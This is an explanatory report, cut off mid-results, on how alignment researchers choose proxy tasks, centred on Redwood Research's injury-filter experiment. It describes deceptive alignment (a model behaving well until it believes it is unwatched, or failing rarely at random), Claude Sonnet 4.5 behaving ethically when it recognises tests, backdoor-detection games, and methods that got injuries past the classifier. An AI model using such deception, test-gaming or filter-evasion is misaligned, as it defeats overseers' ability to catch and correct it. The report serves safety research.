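# Choosing AI alignment research when today's proxy task differs from the future control problem

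## Why alignment researchers work on proxy tasks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Much of it concerns future systems so capable that a failure could be catastrophic for everyone, but researchers can only run experiments on the systems that exist now. They therefore work on proxy tasks, which are problems they can study on current systems and that they think resemble a future problem, called the target problem. In this report, the target problem is keeping powerful AI systems from causing catastrophe. In 2021, for instance, the nonprofit Redwood Research set out to make a language model (a system that learns from text how to continue it) complete stories without ever describing an injury, as a stand-in for a powerful system that must never deceive its creators or kill people.

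### Why the target problem is out of reach

As far as anyone can tell, the dangerous systems do not exist yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agrees with the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Estimates of the time left vary a lot. Most people in the AI safety community expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a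 government within six months.

Developers must research defences against AI risks before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that make those defences necessary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

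Having the future systems available now would only partly help. The direct way to test whether an AI would refuse a real opportunity to seize control is to offer it one, but if the AI takes it, nobody can correct the mistake and repeat the test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe inputs, on which bad behaviour cannot lead to a loss of control, from dangerous inputs, on which it can. Developers do all the training and testing on safe inputs, and the good behaviour then has to hold on dangerous ones.

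Carlsmith does not think it is hopeless to generalize from safe inputs to dangerous ones. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, though Bob has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon without a practice landing there. Generalizing is harder with AI. People may be unable to judge what the AI is doing even on safe inputs, or may see a fault and not know how to train it away. Researchers cannot yet stage some situations. The AI may be working against the tests, and its internal reasoning is hard to read. Fewer inputs are safe as AIs become more capable, because an AI that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run on ordinary computers at all.

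Proxy tasks on current models are attractive because they fall entirely on the safe side of Carlsmith's line, but the doubts about them arise for the same reason.

### Judging outputs well, and never failing badly

Christiano splits the target problem into oversight and high-stakes reliability. Oversight is the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones well enough to train on the judgement. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview with the leader of Redwood's adversarial training team, Filan gives the example of a robot that Amazon hires as chief executive. The company wants to reward the robot for decisions that serve long-run profit, but cannot work out which decisions those are. High-stakes reliability means avoiding even one catastrophic failure during deployment, rather than doing well on average. For example, anyone can see that an AI managing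 a hospital's computers should not wipe the patient records and every backup, but it is hard to make sure that it never does so in a hundred million actions.

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) isolates the problem of saying what "good" is by considering only low-stakes situations. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the AI may do badly for a while, but developers retrain it on the new cases before its mistakes add up to much harm.

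Christiano also gives a formal version, in which an AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most expected utility that a single decision can lose, assuming the AI behaves well from then on. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain on what has just happened. The low-stakes goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the total utility that an aligned model would achieve, meaning that the shortfall is at most a constant times ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, this limit on the total loss is only ten times as large, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for convex problems, roughly those where step-by-step improvement can't get stuck short of the best solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but he argues more loosely that something similar should hold for it.

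This argument depends on ρk, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining catches up. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and even a system that ruins the world on its first day satisfies the bound. High-stakes reliability has to deal with this case. Low-stakes settings can still be unsafe. Christiano points out that a world with many safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate through many small steps that no human understands.

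The two parts also depend on each other. Christiano's *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* suggests handling the high-stakes part by running an AI through large numbers of simulated situations where it could do something terrible, and correcting it when it does. This works only if the overseers can recognise terrible behaviour, so solving this second part requires solving much of the first.

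### The vocabulary of rare failures

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Anthropic uses classifiers to keep its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. A false negative is a dangerous item that the classifier lets through, such as a disguised request for help with a pathogen. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks, such as a vaccine researcher's routine question. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by changing the score at which the classifier blocks an item, but this increases the other kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained of this tradeoff in a 2026 reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that keeping false negatives very low has meant significant false positives, despite months of work on the classifiers, and that biologists joke about how restrictive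 they are.

Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble the ones a model trained on. For a classifier trained on plain English questions, another plain English question is in-distribution, but the same question in cipher is not. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. A company might pay people to reword dangerous requests until its classifier misses one, add that request to the training data with the correct label, and repeat. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood's paper on its story project, adds the condition that the attacks must cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough. Its setting also assumes that overseers can recognise a catastrophe in any new example, but cannot feasibly examine every output once the system is in use. People might check tens of thousands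 of outputs during training, while the deployed system might produce hundreds of millions.

Researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims that it would act on later. For example, it might answer every test question honestly, then sabotage its users' work once it sees convincing signs that the testing is over. In a conversation with Filan, Ziegler described two ways such a model could get through training. It could wait for a striking change that shows it has been deployed, which is the possibility that adversarial testing tries to cover. Or, if it cannot tell training from deployment, it could misbehave at random and very rarely.

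The second strategy needs no unusual input, and it is hard to catch. If a model fails once in a million outputs and people check 30,000 outputs in training, the chance that they see even one failure is about 3 per cent. Over a hundred million outputs in deployment, the same model fails about a hundred times. Ziegler counts deceptive alignment mainly as a high-stakes problem, because a model could behave well in training, even with a perfect training signal, and fail afterwards. He adds that poor oversight makes deceptive alignment more likely, since a model that can fool its overseers can do well in training without acquiring the aims they wanted.

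### What makes a task a proxy

Resemblance to a future problem is a loose standard for choosing a proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of neural networks, tries to set a stricter one. A proxy task has to give objective, empirical feedback and track progress toward a "North Star", the team's name for the project's real goal. Researchers ask in advance whether success on the task would actually make them believe they had come closer to that goal. If it would not, they need a different task.

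The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but it had become good at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that corresponds to suspecting a test, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Such work aims to stop far more capable models from behaving differently under test. Nobody has those models to experiment on, so Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best substitutes available. The 8 per cent figure needs care because, as the DeepMind team says of this kind of task, it is difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the lost suspicion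 and not from a side effect of tampering with the model.

Benchmarks are easy to confuse with proxy tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, used to compare models or methods, and it serves as a proxy task only when the score bears on the target problem. The DeepMind team learned this while working on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found versions that reconstructed the activity more accurately, but it could not say what a better score implied. It learned more by testing whether a detector built on these components would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that it mostly did not.

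An applied task is worth solving for its own sake. Anthropic's biology classifiers, for example, block weapons requests now, which is useful even if their methods don't help with later systems. Redwood's story filter has much the same structure, with almost no tolerance for false negatives. But it was built to produce a program that writes fan fiction without injuries, which has little value unless the methods also help with later systems.

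A toy model is a system small or artificial enough for researchers to follow its workings, such as the small networks that learn to predict moves in the board game Othello and turn out to represent the board internally. Studying a toy model yields an explanation of how it works, but the model has no bearing on the target problem until someone ties a task to it. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait to study, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. In one experiment that Google DeepMind recommends as a pattern, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. That search is the proxy task, and the trainers can tell whether it succeeded because they know the goal.

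### The assumption of continuity

Most proxy work relies on the assumption that dangerous AI will consist of learning systems broadly like today's. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and defend it. They define the current paradigm as large and growing amounts of computation and data, learning and search to turn these into abilities, and better algorithms to make both more efficient. They see two ways the assumption could fail.

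Progress within the current AI paradigm might stall before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm might replace it. DeepMind argues against a stall on the grounds that past gains came from growth in computation, data and efficiency, which can plausibly continue at its historical rate until 2030 and should keep producing gains. It argues against a replacement because money and expertise are already committed to current methods and no mature rival shows similar promise. A stall would make much safety research irrelevant but would also reduce the danger, whereas a replacement would leave the danger in place and make many of DeepMind's plans inappropriate. DeepMind acknowledges that such predictions are hard, and its evidence is strongest for the next few years.

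They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability will not jump suddenly as long as its inputs, such as computation and research effort, grow gradually. This would let researchers test a method on one generation of models, find what breaks on the next and repair it. When Redwood Research started the story project, it similarly hoped that people would have, at every stage, techniques for enforcing worst-case guarantees on the most powerful models of the time, and it thought the way to get there was to begin with the models of 2021.

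The assumption of approximate continuity doesn't limit how fast AI can develop in calendar time. Mother Jones reports METR's finding of November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, already runs very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. That is compatible with the assumption, but it leaves less time to learn from one generation before the next arrives. Not everyone accepts the assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is about a hypothetical "brain-like" AI instead of today's systems.

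Even if present and future systems are broadly alike, a particular task may not be a good stand-in for the target problem. Whoever proposes one must explain what carries over from the task to that problem, and which parts of the task matter and which researchers can ignore or simplify. They must also explain how anyone can tell, before the dangerous systems arrive, that success on the task is evidence of more than skill at it.

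## Matching the features of a proxy task to the future problem

When Redwood Research announced its injury project in 2021, it justified its task about stories by matching each part of the future problem to a part of the task. In the future problem it imagined, the developers of a powerful system have a slow test for behaviour the system must never show, perhaps a person who studies each output or a long deliberation with AI assistance. They need a much faster version of the test that never passes a dangerous output, though it may reject some safe ones. Eventually they want a single model that has learned the cautious test and behaves safely without a checker.

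### How the injury task works

A language model reads three sentences of a story (the prompt) and writes a fourth (the completion). The completion must not introduce an injury or make an existing one worse. Redwood took its prompts from about 300 gigabytes of fan fiction.

In the first stage of the project, Redwood left the story generator unchanged and trained a separate classifier to predict whether a person would say that somebody got hurt in a completion. The generator writes one candidate sentence after another until the classifier accepts one. Because running two models repeatedly for every sentence is slow, Redwood planned a second stage that would train the generator using the classifier as the source of reward. Redwood's 2022 paper covers only the first stage.

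Ziegler and colleagues treat the task as one instance of a general setting with three ingredients:

- A baseline system π takes an input x and produces an output y, possibly with some randomness. In the injury task, π is the story generator, x is the prompt and y is the completion.
- A catastrophe predicate c(x,y) is true when the output is a catastrophe and false otherwise. In the injury task, human contractors decide this by reading the sentence.
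- A performance measure R(π) is the average of a score r(x,π(x)) over ordinary inputs. In the injury task, r is how often a human rater prefers the completion to another one from the unfiltered generator, so 50 per cent means that filtering has cost nothing in quality.

The problem exists only because c takes too many resources to run in deployment. If developers could run it on everything, they would block whatever failed it and would not need to train a filter.

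The goal is a modified system, π̃, that causes far fewer catastrophes than π on both ordinary and unusual inputs, with R almost unchanged. In the injury task, Redwood builds π̃ from a learned filter ĉ(x,y), which outputs 0 for "no injury" and 1 for "injury" and takes far fewer resources to run than c. π̃ never returns a sentence for which ĉ is 1, and the remaining sentences keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the generator would write one of four sentences, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the filter rejects the second and fourth. π̃ then writes the first sentence two-thirds of the time and the third sentence one-third of the time.

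Ziegler and colleagues keep the catastrophe predicate separate from the performance measure, R, although the two could be combined by giving catastrophes an enormous negative score. The separation lets ordinary training improve performance while adversarial training concentrates on a simpler yes-or-no question. The researchers also need R to rule out trivial solutions, such as a filter that never allows an injury because it rejects every sentence. In conversation with Filan, Ziegler described R as a way to measure the "alignment tax", the performance that developers give up to make a system safe. A high tax gives competing developers a strong reason to neglect safety.

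### Which features Redwood kept

Ziegler told Filan that a task can resemble the future problem in many ways, and he found it interesting to decide which similarities to keep and which to relax. The table shows the main choices in the injury task.

| Feature | Injury task | Target problem | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted inputs | Attackers may write any prompt and any completion | A system may meet, or bring about, any kind of situation | Kept |
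| Fuzzy, human-judged predicate | People decide whether a sentence implies an injury | Nobody can define every catastrophe in a program | Kept |
| Tolerance of false positives | The filter may reject many harmless sentences | The system may act cautiously in doubtful cases | Kept |
| Very low failure rate | The aim is as close to zero missed injuries as possible | One failure may be impossible to reverse | Kept |
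| Hidden intent | The models make mistakes but are not trying to cause injuries | The system may behave well until it has a chance to do harm | Relaxed |
| Model capability | Small models, whose failures ordinary readers can recognise | The system may understand more than its overseers | Relaxed |
| Few acceptable answers | Many different sentences would continue the story well | Useful actions may be hard to find | Relaxed |

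Unrestricted inputs matter because the future attacker may be the AI system itself. Redwood let its contractors write completions that the generator was very unlikely to produce, partly because restricting them to likely sentences would have been technically hard and would have slowed them down. But Ziegler and colleagues give a theoretical argument as the main reason. A powerful misaligned system might deliberately try to get past its filter, so researchers should look for every weakness, including those that no current model would exploit. A generator with hidden aims could also change which sentences are likely, so testing the filter only on its usual output would reveal little about what it might write when it was trying to cause harm.

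Using a property that humans must judge keeps researchers from relying on tools they probably won't have later. If a program could recognise injuries, researchers might call it many millions of times or try to prove that the filter agreed with it. Ziegler expects future overseers to face fuzzy questions about the real world, where each judgement takes a lot of effort and nobody can write a formal specification. Even injuries can be fuzzy. Redwood Research's labelling rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, and it had to answer labellers' questions about vampires, which are undead but quite humanlike, and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg.

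This realism slowed the research and limited the methods Redwood could use. An automatic attack can change the words of a violent sentence until the classifier accepts it, but a person still has to check that the new sentence describes an injury. Redwood also could not use formal verification, in which researchers prove that a model satisfies a mathematical specification. Ziegler thought it very reasonable to do research without human judgement, and Redwood's next experiments used predicates that a simple program could check, so the team could try ideas much faster. There is a good case for working with such predicates first, because unrestricted attacks and human judgement are both difficult to handle, and researchers who take on both at once will have trouble telling which one held them back.

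Tolerating false positives makes very low failure rates more plausible. Christiano, who proposed the project, argues that most inputs are obviously safe, so making a model cautious on the riskiest ones does little harm. He expects the same to apply to a powerful system in unfamiliar circumstances, which could behave conservatively until developers had retrained it. The harm from this caution depends on the use. A novelist can ask for another sentence if a harmless duel scene is rejected, but biologists lose help with their work when Anthropic's classifiers block them.

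Reliability engineers count "nines", so 99.99 per cent reliability is four nines. Christiano described Redwood's ambition as something more like ten to thirty nines, far beyond the usual standard in machine learning. Redwood was unsure how many it needed, but suggested enough that it would have to do something new to reach them. In academic work on attacks against image classifiers, Ziegler said, a typical model might withstand about half the attacks. Researchers in that field tend to avoid benchmarks that models have nearly solved, because scores close to 100 per cent leave little room to compare methods. Redwood wanted to study that range, so it chose an easy task that small models could do acceptably and whose failures a large team of non-experts could recognise.

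### Which features Redwood relaxed

An easy task also removes some of the future difficulties. Filan pointed out that a continuation of a story can only make so much sense, so many continuations are about equally good, but winning a game of Go requires a player to steer narrowly toward good moves. A filter that blocks a third of all sentences leaves plenty of reasonable ones, and Redwood's filters rejected about that share with almost no loss of quality. A filter that blocked a third of Go moves at random would often block the only winning move.

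Ziegler agreed, and guessed that on a narrower task Redwood could not have set its filter so conservatively without a significant alignment tax. He and Filan considered narrower tasks, such as writing a sonnet, telling a story with a particular outcome or proving a theorem. Filan could not think what would count as a catastrophe in a mathematical proof, which shows how hard it is to improve one part of an analogy without losing another. The injury task therefore gives weak evidence about how much safety will reduce performance. If people want powerful systems for problems they cannot solve themselves, good answers to those problems are probably rare.

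Redwood had to relax model capability because it expected the full problem to require techniques that the models of 2021 were not capable enough to support. It hoped that its methods would be early versions of those techniques, or at least baselines for comparison. Relaxing capability also removes much of the oversight problem. A reader can recognize a stabbing in a sentence without the writer's help, but a harmful plan from a superhuman system might look harmless to everyone who checks it.

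The models in the injury task also cannot influence which situations they will face later. Filan described a system that steers the world into a situation nobody has tested, and fails only there. Ziegler would count the steering itself as unacceptable behaviour, which oversight should detect, but conceded that Redwood had no systems that tried to do this. Filan suggested a partial substitute in which the generator writes one sentence at a time and each sentence becomes part of the next prompt, so that the model gradually moves away from the prompts the researchers chose. Ziegler found this plausible, but expected the stories to get rather boring, because the filter would keep removing injuries and the text would become more peaceful.

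### The case for the analogy, and honest mistakes

With so many features relaxed, the case for the task depends on whether the remaining ones include the important difficulty. Christiano thinks the overall structure is close to that of the long-term problem. The essential similarity he sees is that the task is extremely easy, but ordinary training still leaves rare failures. A language model should not need to learn much about the world to recognise that someone in a story got hurt, and an AI able to run a laboratory would not need new knowledge to recognise that it should not poison the staff. In both cases, developers want the model to apply what it already understands, without exception, in situations that training rarely or never covered.

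Ordinary training does not guarantee good behavior in the worst case, because it improves average performance on the inputs that turn up. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers as the reward. This method works well on average but gives no good guarantee about the worst case. If a model handles 99,999 sentences correctly and misses one, fixing that one barely improves its average, even if it is the one that matters.

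Christiano also thought the daily work of Redwood's staff resembled the work he wanted done on dangerous models. Many of their techniques for finding and removing failures were already in the academic literature, but he expected the details to change a lot once researchers aimed to eliminate failures instead of reducing them. He hoped AI companies would eventually have large departments for this work, and that these would grow out of experienced teams instead of starting in a crisis. Building that experience is a reason to do the project even if none of its methods are used later.

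He also named one deep difference between the proxy task and the target problem: Redwood's models fail by mistake, while a deceptively aligned model would fail on purpose. For example, when a completion says that a knight's sleeve slowly turned red, Redwood's classifier may let it through because it has not inferred that the knight is bleeding.

Accidental mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour differ in how they change over time and where researchers can expect to find them. Ziegler and colleagues expect accidental mistakes to become less common as systems become more capable, while deliberate misbehaviour becomes more worrying. Training a model to read better should help with mistakes like the knight's sleeve, but it might only make a deceptive model better at recognising a test. Accidental mistakes also tend to occur where the text is hard to understand, so people can look for them by writing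 obscure sentences. A deceptive model might instead fail on a clear input that happens to contain evidence that nobody is watching. After the project, Ziegler wanted tasks in which a model could fail only by acting coherently toward a bad result.

Christiano guessed that the disanalogy made the project less useful by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. He saw the injury task as an easy version of the long-term problem at a time when research on it had barely begun, and he expected some of the gap to close as human attackers used machine-learning tools that improved along with the models. He also warned that he might be biased in the project's favour because he had proposed it and sat on Redwood's board. His guess is reasonable if the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to search systematically for rare failures, because that skill would help with both honest mistakes and deception. If deceptive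 models are good at avoiding the search, practice on honest mistakes could be much less than half as useful.

The analogy requires a predicate that takes a lot of work to check and must never be true, but the predicate doesn't have to be about injuries. In a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the choice of violence had nothing to do with the alignment part of the research. He thought that training a classifier to stop characters from speaking aloud, even after prompts that led up to speech, would be basically the same problem. Redwood's paper also calls the choice arbitrary. The subject can still affect how hard the task is, since it is probably easier to agree on whether someone spoke than on whether a vague remark implies that someone died.

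Yudkowsky was enthusiastic for a different reason from Christiano's. He expected Redwood to succeed at the basic problem but could not predict the further results from the description, which he said was very rare in alignment research. He wanted to know whether people could always fool the classifier after each round of retraining, and how many harmless continuations it would have to exclude to catch all the violent ones. He also wondered whether a classifier trained to prevent "high-impact" events in a few kinds of situation would do so correctly in new ones. A proxy task that only loosely resembles the target problem can still be informative in this way if people with different theories would predict different results.

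### Small changes to images

Redwood's decision to leave inputs unrestricted departed from the usual practice in years of research on image classifiers. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. By 2018 researchers had written many papers on defences and had settled on a standard game. The attacker receives a random image x with its true label y, and may add a change δ of total size at most ε. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the classifier's error, L(x+δ, y). Researchers report how often the classifier mislabels the altered images.

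This game is a convenient stand-in for high-stakes reliability because a computer can score every attack without human judgment. If ε is small enough, the altered image has the same true label as the original, so researchers can avoid the fuzzy predicate by restricting the attacker to small changes.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker had to start from a given image and make a change that nobody could distinguish. They found no compelling example. Gilmer and colleagues also sorted attackers by what they are free to change. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright detector. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and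 a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

The most common example in the literature was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. The limit on δ, the change made to the image, is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

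The game also did not give the worst-case assurance that its language suggested. The standard score is an average over random starting images, and researchers could only estimate it by running particular attacks, which might miss the most damaging change. Later work with better attacks showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues were criticising papers that claimed to improve security, and they accepted that there can be other reasons to study small changes. But when a proxy task is meant to represent catastrophic failure, restricting it to small changes removes much of the problem, because a powerful AI will also meet situations far from its training examples.

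*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, including Christiano, 2018) proposed a contest that removed the restriction. Competitors would build a classifier to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and attackers with full access to its code could submit any picture. An attack would succeed if human judges unanimously agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently chose the other. One successful attack would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

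The contest has most of the structure that Redwood later gave to the injury task. The human judges serve as the catastrophe predicate. A classifier may abstain, as Redwood's filter may reject a harmless sentence, but it must answer correctly on 80 per cent of an ordinary set of pictures so that it can't win by always abstaining. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles for much the same reasons that Redwood chose injuries. People could reliably label any picture, and existing methods could reach perfect accuracy on ordinary ones, but nobody could solve the task without machine learning. They planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, and expected many entries to resist those three and fail against anything else. Any task with a restricted attacker carries this danger, because a defence can succeed by exploiting the restriction.

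The two tasks differ mainly in how they treat unclear cases. In the contest, a picture counts only if every judge finds it obvious, so the classifier can't lose by misclassifying a blurred shape that might be a bird. Redwood also labelled ambiguous sentences and, in training, treated those marked "unsure" as injuries. This made its filter more cautious and made the boundary of the predicate, where people disagree, part of the task.

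### A hidden trigger that someone planted

The contest and the injury task both involve models that fail by accident. To study failures that a model seems to hide, researchers can use backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger and normally on almost everything else. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches each part of this setup to a part of the target problem. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked until 2024.) The original model stands for a reliably cooperative one, and the backdoored model for a deceptively aligned one. The trigger stands for whatever convinces the deceptive model that it is no longer in training.

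Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. They consider functions that take a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1, and a class F of such functions from which the attacker must choose. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
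2. Chance picks the trigger t, a random input from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows t, chooses a backdoored function g from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or g with the trigger. The defender has a complete description of the function and must say which case it is.

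F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. The defender only has to judge the input in hand, as a monitor would while a model runs. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone.

The random trigger in step 2 gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ, and call either function the original. The defender could not tell which one was. For the same reason, the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger t. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already had an odd exception at t and "insert" a backdoor by removing it.

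The main theorem says how rare the backdoor's effects must be for the defender to win. It uses the VC dimension of F, written VC(F), which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which F contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

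max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/VC(F).

In the proof, the defender uses the function they received to label a random sample of inputs, predicts the answer on the suspicious input from those labels alone, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because g differs from f so rarely that most samples include no input where they disagree, so the predictions show what f would have answered. Suppose VC(F) is 1,000 and g differs from f on one input in a million. Each sample can then contain about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5 per cent of the time. If g may differ on one input in a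 thousand, the attacker can concentrate D on 1,000 inputs for which every pattern of answers is possible and reverse the answer only at the trigger. The defender can then only guess, because the altered pattern is as plausible as the original.

The defender's winning strategy may not work against deceptive alignment. ARC reasons that a deceptive model which differed from a cooperative one more often than about 1/VC(F) would misbehave often enough during training to be corrected, leaving only the cases in which the defender can win. But the winning strategy relies on a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own careful reasoning about whether it was in training. Learning a new model from examples could also produce deception again, since learning produced it the first time. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their strategy exploits this flaw in the analogy.

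The theorem also sets no limit on computing time, and the strategy in its proof takes exponentially long. When the defender must work in polynomial time, roughly the time a practical program could take, whether defence is feasible depends on F. It is feasible whenever a program can efficiently learn the functions in F from examples. It is not feasible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker can build a function from a secret key, reverse its answer on the trigger, and scramble the circuit so that no efficient program can find the change. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. Researchers already have great difficulty understanding how ordinary networks work.

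One of the paper's smaller results may be a better guide to the future problem. A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on its input. Only about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches the end of a particular chain of 20 tests, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long chain. The defender can count the tests applied to the suspicious input and report a backdoor if there are too many, without any examples or learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic", because it examines how the function computes its output. They expect that a method would transfer well to deceptive alignment if it could spot the mechanism by which a model infers that it is in training, but they have few examples of mechanistic defences to build on.

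ARC notes that the rules of such a game are hard to choose because an unrestricted attacker always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. It proposes several variants to replace the random trigger. One would let the attacker choose the trigger if it met a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would give the defender a record of the attacker's computations, because developers can observe a model's whole training process as well as the finished model. In the circuit example, a defender who had the secret key could easily find the trigger.

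## What the injury-classifier experiment found

Redwood Research began the injury project in August 2021. It planned to improve its classifier until nobody on the team knew of an unsafe sentence the classifier let through, and then to offer a bounty to anyone who could find one. The finished filter let very few injuries through in ordinary stories. But the adversarial training, the main point of the project, made no measurable difference on those stories, and a determined researcher could still get a description of a gruesome death past the filter in under an hour.

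### Building the filter

The story generator was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood trained further on fan fiction. Redwood mistakenly used the first files of its archive in alphabetical order, most of which were stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a character asked the narrator's name, the generated reply was "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time. Redwood kept this generator because it had already collected data with it. In conversation with Filan, Ziegler accepted that the tests may therefore cover a narrow range of injuries, and that a weaker generator may have made it easier to filter stories without making them worse.

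The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model with 304 million parameters. Labellers went by the most natural reading of each sentence. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. More than 100 people labelled sentences, but 25 of them did over 95 per cent of the labelling.

Injuries are rare in fan fiction, so Ziegler and colleagues wrote rules to find likely ones. For example, the word "sliced" near "sword", with no "bread" nearby, was a strong sign of an injury. The first training set had 166,210 sentences with their prompts, about 10 per cent of them injurious. Ordinary training on data like this left obvious gaps. In September 2021, an early classifier accepted the sentence "It had the effect that you'd expect" after a prompt in which the narrator shoots at a man.

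### Three kinds of attack

In the first round of attacks, contractors typed any prompt and completion into a web page, which showed the classifier's estimate of the probability of an injury. They could submit a sentence involving an injury once that estimate fell below 5 per cent. This produced 1,492 training examples. Surge AI, a labelling company that supplied many of the attackers, found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience did best. Euphemisms and double negatives failed. Poetic descriptions, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood, worked better. So did misdirection, in which the text explains that a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button in time, and then mentions only that time ran out.

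In the second round, Redwood had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, paraphrase the successful attacks. Redwood discarded paraphrases the classifier already caught and had people label the rest, which takes much less time than inventing new attacks. This added 12,514 examples, but only 21 per cent of them were injurious.

For the third round, Redwood built tools to help its contractors edit sentences that were already injurious. The tools highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. One recorded session started with a sentence about searching over a hundred bodies in a building, which scored 67 per cent. After 23 minutes of replacements, the bodies were "mummified" and "rotting", the narrator was hoping to meet a "Lone Wanderer", and the score was 0.2 per cent.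 This round added 4,904 training examples.

Redwood then trained four classifiers for a final comparison. The baseline trained only on the ordinary story data, and each later classifier's training data also included the examples from one more attack. Redwood removed one ordinary example for every attack example it added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of sentences.

### What filtering achieved

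Redwood chose the lowest blocking threshold that left the stories about as good as before, a score of roughly 0.2 per cent. At that threshold, people preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.2 to 49.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. The filters blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, including one about a large red button on the back of a truck.

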